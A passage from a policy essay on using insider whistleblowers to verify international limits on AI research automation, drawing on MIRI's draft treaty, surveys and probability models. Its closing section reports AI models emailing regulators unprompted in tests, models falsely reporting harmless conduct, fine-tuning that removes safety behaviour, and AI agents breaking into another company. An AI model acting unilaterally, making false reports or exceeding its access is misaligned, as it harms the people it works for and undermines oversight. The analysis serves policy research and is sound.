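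The programme could also reach people outside the laboratories. A Prover that wanted to defeat monitoring built into its chips would probably need specialists in hardware security, who are scarce. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and perhaps a handful of very good groups that all knew each other. The Verifier could offer most of these specialists a chance to talk.

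Baker and colleagues also consider the case where the engineers are themselves AI systems. A treaty could require companies to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could remove this behaviour or never add it, but a person would have to make that change or omission and could report it. There might then be very few human witnesses, but probably at least one.

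### The clauses in MIRI's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty with a commentary. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, register and monitor AI chips, and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. The treaty's tenth article protects people who report violations.

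The article covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else who discloses material information in good faith. They may report actual, attempted or planned violations, as well as other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. The article voids contract terms that would prevent such disclosures, including non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. A laboratory could therefore not sue an engineer for breach of contract over such a report, even if domestic law allowed it before the treaty.

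The treaty also protects family members and close associates who help an informant or are in danger because of the report. Governments must prevent reprisals against all of them, from demotion and visa cancellation to violence and imprisonment. Mistreating an informant violates the treaty, and its Executive Council can respond by requiring more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. Parties must also offer informants and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents that guarantee safe conduct, and coordinate secure transit.

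Asylum is meant to stop a government from silencing an employee by threatening her relatives, but it works only if she and her relatives can leave, and their home state controls the airports. The legal basis is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues think the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment to establish that people persecuted for reporting AI violations qualify. They cite two American laws as precedents: a 1949 law that admitted up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Programmes of that size could take in a good share of the technical staff of the leading AI companies, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about 5,000 people.

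They leave out financial rewards because other states might see such payments as bribes to defect. It is also unclear who would pay. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. A treaty that collects no fines would have no money to share, which may be why Szilard wanted the accused government to pay.

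The draft also contains a serious contradiction. The Coalition Technical Body, which would run the treaty from day to day, must keep informants' identities confidential and allow anonymous reporting. But the same article requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese laboratory, her own government would receive the report, and an American informant would face the same problem. Scher and colleagues include the second rule because neither country would trust an agency to judge the evidence for it. The treaty could let the body withhold a report from the government it concerns, at least until an inspection is over. Alternatively, informants could speak directly to the other side, as they would in the building that Baker and colleagues propose.

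### How other designs treat the insider

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. It places whistleblowers, satellites and customs data among those that need little or none. A government could, on its own initiative, offer protection, money, anonymous channels, legal support and help across borders to any foreign insider willing to talk. As an example of financial rewards, the paper describes a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' funds a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

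Wasil and colleagues recognise that a determined state could stop its employees from making contact. They suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, an idea they credit to Baker. These interviews require the state's consent, so the most useful form of whistleblowing doesn't fit where they classify it, among methods that don't need consent. A government that relies on deterrence without a treaty can advertise rewards and asylum, but it can't arrange the routine visits that would hide which employees had accepted the offers.

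Another MIRI report, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2024), starts with hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that a government checking an agreement needs to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting systems can do. That information would be a good basis for a limit on computing, but not for a limit on automation.

Harack and colleagues list the burden of proof for negative claims, such as the claim that no secret project exists, among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. A reporting channel may receive no reports for a year because the state is honest or because it has frightened its engineers into silence.

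### What makes research restrictions easier or harder to check

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research, without settling which kinds. He lists 28 methods, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most likely to expose a covert project. For laboratories that have declared themselves, he prefers automated methods, such as software that reviews code and monitors what AI systems are working on.

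Scher sees some reasons for optimism. While humans drive the research, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors could keep in touch with many of them. If governments made the research a crime, most individuals and companies would stop, and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A criminal ban would also make it harder for a manager to pass off a secret project as ordinary work.

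Some AI research needs so few chips that it can be hard to detect. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of them using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, Nvidia chips that companies use by the thousand. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at full scale, so a project to advance the frontier of AI would probably need larger trials, with more chips and more people who could notice them.

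Automation makes verification that relies on people harder. Until AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project needs both experts and computing. After that, Scher argues, it needs only computing, and a model is easy to copy and much harder to find than a team of scientists. He sees one advantage in that inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than anyone would want them to monitor people. They can do so only where they know the systems exist.

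### A rule that an engineer can recognise

An engineer can often tell whether a training run breaks a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations by a computer) and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². Sixteen H100 chips reach 10²² operations in about a week, and 1,600 would reach 10²⁴ in the same time. Someone who knew how many chips were running and for how long could therefore use simple arithmetic to check whether a run exceeded either threshold.

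Their restrictions on research are vaguer, and cover work that would "materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence. An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, covers improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would increase their capabilities or efficiency. An engineer rarely knows in advance whether an experiment will meet either description. Both versions assign a special division to interpret the restrictions and answer researchers' questions, so a cautious engineer could ask before starting. But someone who suspects her employer of a violation needs to be able to recognise it without first writing to an official.

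"Too much automation" would be even harder to recognise. Here are two ways in which a treaty might express it:

- The share rule: AI systems shall carry out no more than half of a laboratory's research work, measured in workdays.
- The approval rule: no training run of more than 10²² operations shall begin until a named employee has read the plan and approved it in writing.

The table applies both to four cases.

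| Case | Share rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do three-quarters of the work, but people read and approve the plan for every large run | Broken | Kept |
| One team in a large company lets a model choose and start its own large runs | Probably kept | Broken |
| A manager approves 200 plans a day without reading them | Depends on the rest of the laboratory | Broken, though the records look correct |
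| Agents design and carry out thousands of small experiments with no human involvement | Probably broken | Kept |

The first case resembles OpenAI in August 2026, when agents did 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday, or about 76 per cent of the work. An employee could not judge this share herself, since she sees only her own team and the result depends on whom the company counts as a researcher. Inspectors could check it better from logs and payrolls. If the treaty used this share as a rule for informants, heavily automated teams would send mistaken reports, and the single team in the second case, which is the more dangerous case, would send none.

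Under the approval rule, an employee can see that a run has started, look up who approved it and ask that person about it. Inspectors can also ask the approver what the run was for, and the approver should be able to explain. The third case shows that the rule needs a limit on how many plans one person may approve in a day, with a set of closely related runs counting as one plan. Colleagues would notice if a manager exceeded the limit.

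The fourth case is harder to fix. Developers worked out around half of the innovations in Barnett's study with less than about 10²¹ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10²¹ would still miss them, even though it would cover any run that kept sixteen H100s busy for more than about seventeen hours. A threshold low enough to catch them would make large laboratories seek approval for much of their everyday work, and the approvers would soon stop reading the requests.

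*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, a 2026 proposal for stationing foreign inspectors inside laboratories, suggests two further measures that could help with small experiments. Inspectors could limit how long agents may work on their own and monitor how much computing a company uses to run AI systems internally. An engineer could recognise a breach of the time limit if the treaty gave a figure, such as eight hours of work before a person must decide whether the agent should continue. Data-centre staff could help inspectors check the computing. The proposal would also forbid AI systems to start training runs or authorise a model's release, which is close to the approval rule.

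Under that proposal, inspectors would have access to company messages, work logs, code and computing records, so they would depend less on informants coming forward. Informants could still help by telling inspectors that a record was false or that a team had moved its real discussions elsewhere.

### From a report to an inspection

Suppose an engineer reports that a model has started large training runs by itself, in a hall that her company declared was for serving customers. Under MIRI's draft, her report would go to the Coalition Technical Body's Information Consolidation division. The division would compare it with the company's declarations, intelligence from governments, and a register of chips that each party must update at least every 90 days.

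Technical evidence could support part of her story. Scher and colleagues point out that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than serving customers does, so network measurements might show that the hall had been used to train models. The measurements could not show whether a person had approved the runs. If the Verifier also had the routine visits that Baker and colleagues propose, it could ask everyone who works in the hall who starts the runs there. The Verifier would be wise to ask this at every visit from the beginning, so that nobody could infer from the question that someone had made a report.

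The next step would be to ask the accused government for an explanation. It would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But the request would also warn the laboratory, so for a serious report, a party might prefer to go straight to a challenge inspection, which the draft permits when there is credible information about dangerous AI activities.

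The Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The version of *Article X* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only a majority, but on a council of two, a majority is both votes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Scher notes, a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no state has ever requested one. Other Council members would see a veto and could draw their own conclusions from it, but they would not see the logs.

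If the Council agreed, the host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. This makes sense for chemical weapons, where someone has to carry the evidence out. But a technician can alter an approval record in a few minutes without removing anything from the site, so inspectors would need evidence that predated the accusation. Scher mentions one possible source, a cryptographically signed ledger of a laboratory's code, which the laboratory could not rewrite later without detection. Inspectors could compare the records they found with a similar ledger of training runs and approvals.

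Both the state requesting an inspection and the state being inspected would have to approve the inspectors, who could pass on to the Council only information relevant to the treaty. No party would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. This limit prevents harassment but makes screening reports essential. If the division received 400 reports about one country in a year, inspectors could follow up at most one in twenty with a visit.

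The limit of 20 inspections also makes informants harder to protect. When inspectors go directly to a particular hall, the company will ask who knew about it, and that may be only five people. Inspectors could disguise the source by visiting other halls in the same week, but if each hall was a separate site, every decoy visit would use up one of the inspections.

### How much one report should change a government's mind

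A report is evidence, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is violating the treaty this year. If there is a violation, the chance that someone reports it is 60 per cent. If there is none, there is still a 10 per cent chance of a report from someone who is mistaken or malicious. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The probability of a violation after a report is then

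(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.030 ÷ 0.125 = 24 per cent.

In a thousand such years, the rival would violate the treaty in 50, and 30 of those would produce a report. It would comply in the other 950, but 95 of those would also produce a report. Only 30 of the 125 years with a report would therefore include a real violation. A report makes a violation almost five times as likely, but the rival is still about three times as likely to have complied as to have violated the treaty.

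The absence of a report is weaker evidence than a report. With the same figures, a year without a report lowers the probability of a violation from 5 to 2.3 per cent. If automation left so few witnesses that only 20 per cent of violations led to a report, a year without one would lower the probability only to 4.5 per cent, and a report would raise it only to 9.5 per cent, assuming that false reports stayed as common as before.

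In this example, reducing false reports helps more than encouraging more people to speak. If the chance that someone reports a real violation rose from 60 to 90 per cent, a report would raise the probability of a violation to 32 per cent. If screening instead cut the chance of a false report from 10 to 2 per cent without losing any true reports, a report that passed screening would raise the probability to 61 per cent. This is a good argument for paying only for confirmed reports and for writing rules that an engineer can apply without guessing.

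A second report would also raise the probability, from 24 to about 65 per cent, if it were independent of the first. Reports from two engineers who share an office may not be independent, because both may have misread the same log or one may have persuaded the other. The Verifier would therefore learn more from reports by an engineer and an accountant who have never met.

Suppose the government is considering an attack on the laboratory and believes the rival's project would do it ten times as much harm as an attack would, including the harm from retaliation. If an attack were certain to stop the project, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of a violation was above 10 per cent. The government would hold back at 5 per cent but attack at 24 per cent, and about three in four attacks at that probability would hit a laboratory that had kept the treaty.

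An inspection could change that decision. Suppose inspectors find convincing evidence in 80 per cent of real violations and wrongly think they have found it in 5 per cent of innocent cases. A positive finding would raise the probability of a violation from 24 per cent to about 83 per cent, while a clean inspection would lower it to about 6 per cent. The government would have a much better reason to attack after a positive finding, and would no longer have one after a clean inspection.

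Waiting is also risky. If the government first asked for an explanation and then called for an inspection, it might lose about a week. In the scenario of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, where automated research runs ten times faster, the rival would make about ten weeks' worth of ordinary progress in that week. This would rarely justify skipping the inspection, unless the government already had good reason to think that the project was within days of completion. A report that an agent started a training run without approval would not be enough reason to think so. The 24 per cent is the probability of a breach of the rule, and a laboratory can break the rule years before it fully automates its research.

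MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, allows states to take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, where there is credible evidence of a project to develop superintelligence. States should use force only as a last resort, after sanctions and other measures, except in emergencies. The draft does not specify how probable a violation must be for evidence to count as credible. A treaty could reduce the danger of an attack based on a false report by stating that a single uncorroborated report justifies an inspection but never an attack.

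Without such a clause, a third country or a faction that wanted a war could try to start one by planting a false report. They would be more tempted to do so the more readily a government was known to attack on the basis of one informant's report. If planted reports raised the chance of a false alarm from 10 to 30 per cent, a report would raise the probability of a violation only to 9.5 per cent, and even the government in this example would no longer have grounds to attack.

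## How likely insiders are to report

Since no treaty limits AI research automation, nobody can measure how often insiders would report a breach. The nearest evidence comes from opinion polls, surveys of AI company staff, experiments on students and records of corporate fraud. Many more people say they would report wrongdoing than actually do, and the difference matters most when only a few people know about it.

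### The 1958 poll

In 1958, the American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates abroad polled people in six countries about disarmament and inspection by the public, using samples that matched each country's population by sex and age. According to Rotblat, clear majorities in all six countries wanted citizens to have a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half of those interviewed said they would report one themselves. Men and women gave similar answers.

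Among scientists and engineers, 84 per cent were willing to report, compared with 69 per cent of other people. Rotblat concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group for any such scheme. They made up only about 1.5 per cent of the samples, but a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the group had at least about forty members. That would take some 2,700 respondents, which six national polls could easily have included. A bigger weakness is that the figures pool all six countries. If the scientists came mostly from countries where people in general were more willing to report, part of the gap reflects country rather than occupation.

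All six countries polled were democracies. Rotblat suggested repeating the poll in the former Soviet Union and in countries that wanted nuclear weapons. Answers from those countries would have been more useful, but also harder to trust. The pollsters also asked about a hypothetical weapon that somebody else was building, whereas an AI researcher would have to report her own employer, and perhaps a close colleague, for work that had been legal until the treaty came into force.

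### Surveys of AI company staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, has run an anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that 55 per cent of respondents did not know their employer had a whistleblowing policy, although the company claimed to have one. Over 90 per cent could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

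A treaty could remove some of these obstacles. If every employee visited the Verifier's building each month, as Baker and colleagues propose, they would all know where to report. An engineer could also tell more easily that nobody had approved a training run than that a model was dangerous. So the low confidence Koch found partly results from the lack of a proper channel and a clear rule.

AIWI recruited respondents largely through its own network. People who answer a survey from a whistleblowing charity probably know more about whistleblowing than their colleagues do, so the survey may understate how common ignorance of company policies is. Respondents may also distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. Staff at some companies are harder to reach than at others. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* quotes AIWI as saying that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist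 letter over a campaign directed at the company's staff.

A later AIWI survey, designed with Coventry University, is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI tries to screen out impostors by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer. Like the 1958 poll, the survey leaves out people who work under authoritarian governments.

Fear may be harder to remove than ignorance. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42 per cent mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. The agency published the survey on its own blog, and the question covered accuracy and capability as well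 as safety, so the 82 per cent could include people who let an exaggerated slide pass as well as people who kept quiet about a dangerous test result. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the fears are plausible. An insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels, rather than dismissal.

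### From saying to doing

*To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) compared what students predicted they would do with what other students did. An experimenter at a Dutch university asked each of 149 students to write a statement recommending a sensory-deprivation study to other students, after telling them that earlier participants had panicked. They could refuse, or report him to an ethics committee by putting a form in a box. About 77 per cent complied, 14 per cent refused and 9 per cent reported him. Of 138 other students who were given a description of the same situation, nearly two-thirds predicted that they would report the experimenter, and 4 per cent that they would comply.

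The students had little to lose and only a few minutes to decide, whereas an engineer would have much more to lose but would also have months to think and could talk to a lawyer. The experiment shows why nobody should use the 69 or 84 per cent from 1958 as a reporting rate for AI laboratories, though it can't supply a rate itself. If each of five people who knew about a violation had a 69 per cent chance of reporting it, all five would stay silent only about three times in a thousand.

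At AI companies too, more people seem to hold critical opinions than act on them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, a colleague wrote that he had only made public "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). More people have since talked to reporters anonymously, including many of the more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Talking to a journalist about a general danger is still much easier than giving a foreign inspector evidence against one's own team.

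The best field evidence on rewards comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had brought 17 per cent of them to light. The share was 41 per cent in health care, where federal law often gives informants part of what the government recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that money helps. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged retaliation in the form of dismissal, resignation under pressure or a significant change in duties. The study covered only frauds that came to light, so it can't show what share of all frauds employees report.

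A reward for AI staff would have to make up for the shares they might lose by reporting. AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) cites projections that OpenAI's stock compensation reached $4.4 billion in 2024, more than its revenue that year. Szilard's million dollars, unadjusted for inflation, might not cover a senior researcher's losses.

Insiders also tend to tell their employer first. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures for 2021, in which about 75 per cent of the whistleblowers who received awards had first raised their concerns internally. Internal reporting is usually good for companies, which can fix a problem before it becomes a scandal, but under a treaty it would warn a guilty manager, who could alter the approval records or move the engineer to another project before inspectors heard from her. The Verifier would therefore need to persuade staff to come to it first.

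### The chance of at least one report

A simple model shows how the number of people who know affects the chance of a leak. Suppose n people know about a violation, and each has the same probability p of reporting it within a year, whatever the others do. Each stays silent with probability 1 − p. Because their decisions are independent, the probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is whatever remains:

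1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Published lists of contributors suggest how large n could be. Baker and colleagues give counts of 287 for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini, but both models date from 2023. Later lists vary even more. DeepSeek credited about 200 people for DeepSeek-V3, while Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors. AIWI mentions teams of nearly 2,000 behind Meta's Llama models and about 100 behind Apple's, both in 2025. It puts the group that launched OpenAI's coding agent Codex that year at about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two sales and marketing staff and a product manager.

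The table gives the chance of at least one report in a year if everyone in such a group knew about a violation.

| People who know | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,254 (Gemini contributors, 2023) | 71% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 287 (GPT-4 contributors, 2023) | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 100 (Apple's model team, 2025) | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 17 (Codex launch team, 2025) | 2% | 16% | 58% |
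| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 23% |

If p is 1 per cent, it takes 69 witnesses to make a report more likely than not, and 230 to raise the chance to 90 per cent. A contributor list probably overestimates n, because many people on it worked on data, safety tests or product design and might never learn who had started a particular training run.

Nobody knows p, but Koch's guesses in the Cognitive Revolution interview allow a rough estimate. He thought a few thousand people worldwide were well placed to see the most serious problems, and that perhaps dozens of them might come forward before AI far surpasses humans. If that meant 36 people out of 3,000 over five years, each person's chance of reporting would be 0.24 per cent a year. At this rate, the chance of at least one report in a given year would be about 50 per cent with 287 witnesses, but only 7 per cent with 30. However, p should be higher for someone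 who has seen a serious violation, because most of the people in Koch's estimate never will.

The physicist David Robert Grimes arrived at a much lower figure in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), which estimated how long large conspiracies could stay secret. He used three that had been exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, unreliable forensic science at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. From the number of people involved and how long each secret lasted, he estimated that a given person had about a four in a million chance per year of exposing the conspiracy, on the assumptions most favourable to the conspirators. At that rate, even if all 1,254 Gemini contributors knew about a violation, the chance of a report within a year would be about 0.5 per cent.

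Grimes used a slightly different formula. He assumed that leaks arrive at random over time, at a yearly rate of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so that the chance of exposure after t years is

1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ))

With 287 people and p = 1 per cent, this formula gives a 61 per cent chance of exposure in the first year, against 94 per cent in the simple model. The yearly rate can never exceed one leak, however many people know, so the first-year chance can't exceed 63 per cent. If n shrinks because conspirators die, the formula can also give a falling chance that the secret has ever come out, which is impossible.

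Grimes's estimate of p could be too high or too low. Every conspiracy he used had failed, and including successful ones would lower p. But he also counted people who probably knew nothing, for example by including the NSA's whole staff of around 30,000. Counting only those who understood the secret would raise p, perhaps greatly. Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing would have leaked, so a low p was the cautious choice. A government that relies on leaks to detect violations should also prefer a low estimate, because too high a value would make it overconfident that silence means compliance.

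### Why one witness's silence is linked to another's

The simple model assumes that witnesses decide independently whether to report and that the violator chooses them without regard to loyalty. A violator would try to make both assumptions false.

Loyalty screening can make a report less likely by changing who witnesses a violation. Suppose 30 of a company's 300 employees would each report a violation with a probability of 10 per cent, and the other 270 never would. A team of 30 picked at random would produce a report about 26 per cent of the time. If the manager could spot eight in ten of the potential informants and leave them out, the chance would fall to about 6 per cent. A survey of all the company's staff would not detect this change, because their average willingness to report would still be 1 per cent.

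Fear affects everyone at a company at once. Suppose that at half of all companies each employee has a 2 per cent chance of reporting, and at the other half everyone is too frightened to report. The average is again 1 per cent, but the chance of a report from 287 people falls from 94 to 50 per cent. More witnesses would not raise it above 50 per cent, because nobody at the frightened companies would report. With only five witnesses, the chance hardly changes. Shared fear therefore lowers the chance most when there are many witnesses, which is when the simple model gives the highest chance of a report.

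Companies can create such fear, whether or not they mean to. According to AIWI, insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and had used it to work out which employees had seen information that leaked. Later that year OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers deny. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) treats the case as a warning about self-regulation. Koch, Turner and Scorah all have an interest in stronger protection for whistleblowers, but the dismissals could frighten the researchers' colleagues whichever side was right. Discussing an earlier dismissal in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali,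 Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation, and that the remaining staff notice this.

People may also stay silent because they expect someone else to speak. In a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma (1985), each of n people gains a benefit b if at least one of them acts, but anyone who acts pays a cost c. In the symmetrical equilibrium, where everyone acts with the same probability q, each is indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting gives b − c for certain. Waiting gives b unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the two equal gives (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so the probability that nobody acts is

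(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

If reporting would hurt a witness half as much as a report would benefit each of them, the chance that somebody reports is 75 per cent with two witnesses, 58 per cent with five and 51 per cent with thirty. The chance falls as the group grows, whereas in the simple model it rises. Real engineers don't calculate like this, and some would report from conscience whatever their colleagues did. But an engineer who knows that 300 others have seen the same logs could reasonably wonder why she should be the one to report.

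The routine visits that Baker and colleagues propose might weaken this effect. An inspector would question each employee alone, and the employee would find it harder to wait for someone else to report when the only ways to avoid reporting were to lie or stay silent.

Compartmentalisation reduces n. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch for The Cognitive Revolution, recalled a former OpenAI engineer saying he was often not allowed to tell the man next to him what he was working on. If a company divides 287 people into groups that each know one part of the work, perhaps only the half-dozen who see how the parts fit could recognise a violation. An inspector could still combine what the others know, but none of them would know enough to report a violation.

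Willingness to report can also spread. The Irish Times reported that after Coxon's resignation, workers at several companies discussed how to organise, and some urged their executives to pause development. One public example might raise p for everyone in the industry. Reports would then become more likely on average, but governments would still find silence hard to interpret, because staff at a company where nobody had spoken might all be waiting for someone else to go first.

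### Fewer people and less time

Automation reduces n by removing the people who do the research. It could also shorten the time in which anyone can report. If p stays the same from year to year, the chance of at least one report over t years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ, where nt is the number of person-years for which people know the secret. A year-long project with 287 witnesses involves 287 person-years. If automation cut the staff to 30 and made the work ten times faster, as in the scenario of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the same project would take about five weeks and involve three person-years. With p = 1 per cent, the chance of a report before the project finished would fall from 94 to 3 per cent.

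A small team can work fast without full automation. The Codex team went from its first lines of code to a public launch in seven weeks, according to a former member's account that AIWI summarises. Seventeen people working for seven weeks make 2.3 person-years, which at p = 1 per cent gives a 2 per cent chance of a report before the launch. Codex was a legitimate product that the team wanted to publicise, but a secret project of that size and length would give informants very little time to report.

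When p is small, the chance of a report depends almost entirely on the product of n, p and t. If the number of witnesses falls tenfold, each remaining witness would have to be ten times as likely to report to make up for it. The health-care figures suggest that better rewards and protection might double or triple that likelihood. But with 30 people and five weeks, p would have to rise from 1 per cent to over 60 per cent a year to restore the 94 per cent chance, and nobody has shown that rewards or protection could raise it that far.

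Some witnesses would remain even after automation, since a laboratory would still need managers, engineers, overseers and people to buy the chips, but their silence would not be reassuring unless the project was slow. Suppose five managers know everything but have so much to lose that each has only a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting in a year. Twelve engineers who maintain the agents each have a 1 per cent chance, and forty people in data centres and finance, who see only traces of the project, each have a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance of at least one report is then 17 per cent in a year, but only about 2 per cent in five weeks.

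People outside the company might also report. Koch mentions suppliers and the independent organisations that test models before release. In 2025 he was unsure whether these testers could use the companies' internal reporting systems. They also depend on the companies for access, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. A treaty could let them contact the Verifier directly. They would be more useful for judging what a model can do than for finding out who directed the research behind it.

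Former employees may be the most promising addition. If a laboratory dismissed 200 researchers because agents had taken over their work, each of them would know how far automation had gone by the day they left. They would no longer have a job to protect, and some would be angry. With p = 1 per cent, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the 200 would report in the following year. A careful violator would avoid such dismissals by moving researchers to harmless projects or by starting the automated work at a new site with a small, trusted team. The Verifier could interview everyone who leaves a laboratory, and could ask what had replaced the researchers if many were suddenly transferred.

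A treaty could also keep the number of insiders from falling too far by requiring a minimum number of human approvers for large training runs, drawn from different departments and replaced at regular intervals. If 12 people held the job at any time and all of them were replaced every three months, 48 people would know first-hand how the laboratory worked within a year. Rotation would also interfere with loyalty screening, especially if the company could not choose the replacements alone. Companies would probably resist rotation because it would make trade secrets harder to protect.

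### AI agents as informants

If agents replace the researchers, they could in principle also serve as witnesses, if companies trained them to report violations, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Agents would see every instruction they received, and they would have no shares to lose and no family for a government to threaten.

In tests, some AI models have reported wrongdoing without being told to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), which describes the model's safety tests, includes a case in which the model found falsified clinical-trial data at a fictional drug company and emailed the US Food and Drug Administration. The testers had given it access to email and told it to act boldly in pursuit of its values, which is unusual in ordinary use. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that reporting rates varied widely between model families,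 rose when the instructions encouraged the agent to act morally, and fell when the assigned task was more complex. An agent working on a difficult research project may therefore be less likely to report wrongdoing than one in a simple test.

False reports by AI models are a serious risk. In October 2025, Anthropic used Petri, a tool that runs automated conversations to probe a model's behaviour, to test 14 models in fictional organisations. Some tried to report conduct that the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have responded to signs of a scandal, such as secrecy and complicit managers, without assessing whether anyone was doing harm. Research laboratories also keep many secrets, so models working in them could make similar false reports.

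Even a very low error rate would overwhelm inspectors if agents did enough work. Suppose a laboratory's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and mistake one in 100,000 for a violation. They would send about 36 false reports a year, while MIRI's draft treaty obliges a state to accept no more than 20 challenge inspections. A violator could also deliberately cause more false reports by giving agents tasks that looked suspicious but broke no rule.

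Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. It says that Claude should basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. A treaty could change part of this by authorising one channel and defining what an agent should send through it. The agent would then be following a rule that its developer had accepted, and noticing a missing approval would take less judgement than recognising fraud.

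The company would still control the AI witness. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training GPT-3.5 on just ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents, could undo much of its refusal to help with harmful requests. They did not test whether training could also stop a model from reporting, but there is little reason to think that would be harder. One engineer with access to the model could probably do it in an afternoon. Baker and colleagues hope that this engineer would report the change, but if an insider's chance of reporting (p) is 1 per cent, one person is a very weak safeguard.

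A violator might not need to alter the model to prevent reports. It could deny its agents email, tell them that every run was already approved, or split the work so that no agent saw enough to recognise a violation. Containment also keeps agents from reporting, but companies need it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody would want to give such agents an unrestricted connection to the outside world. A reporting channel would have to carry only short, fixed messages to the Verifier, so that an agent could not use it to escape or leak the company's research.

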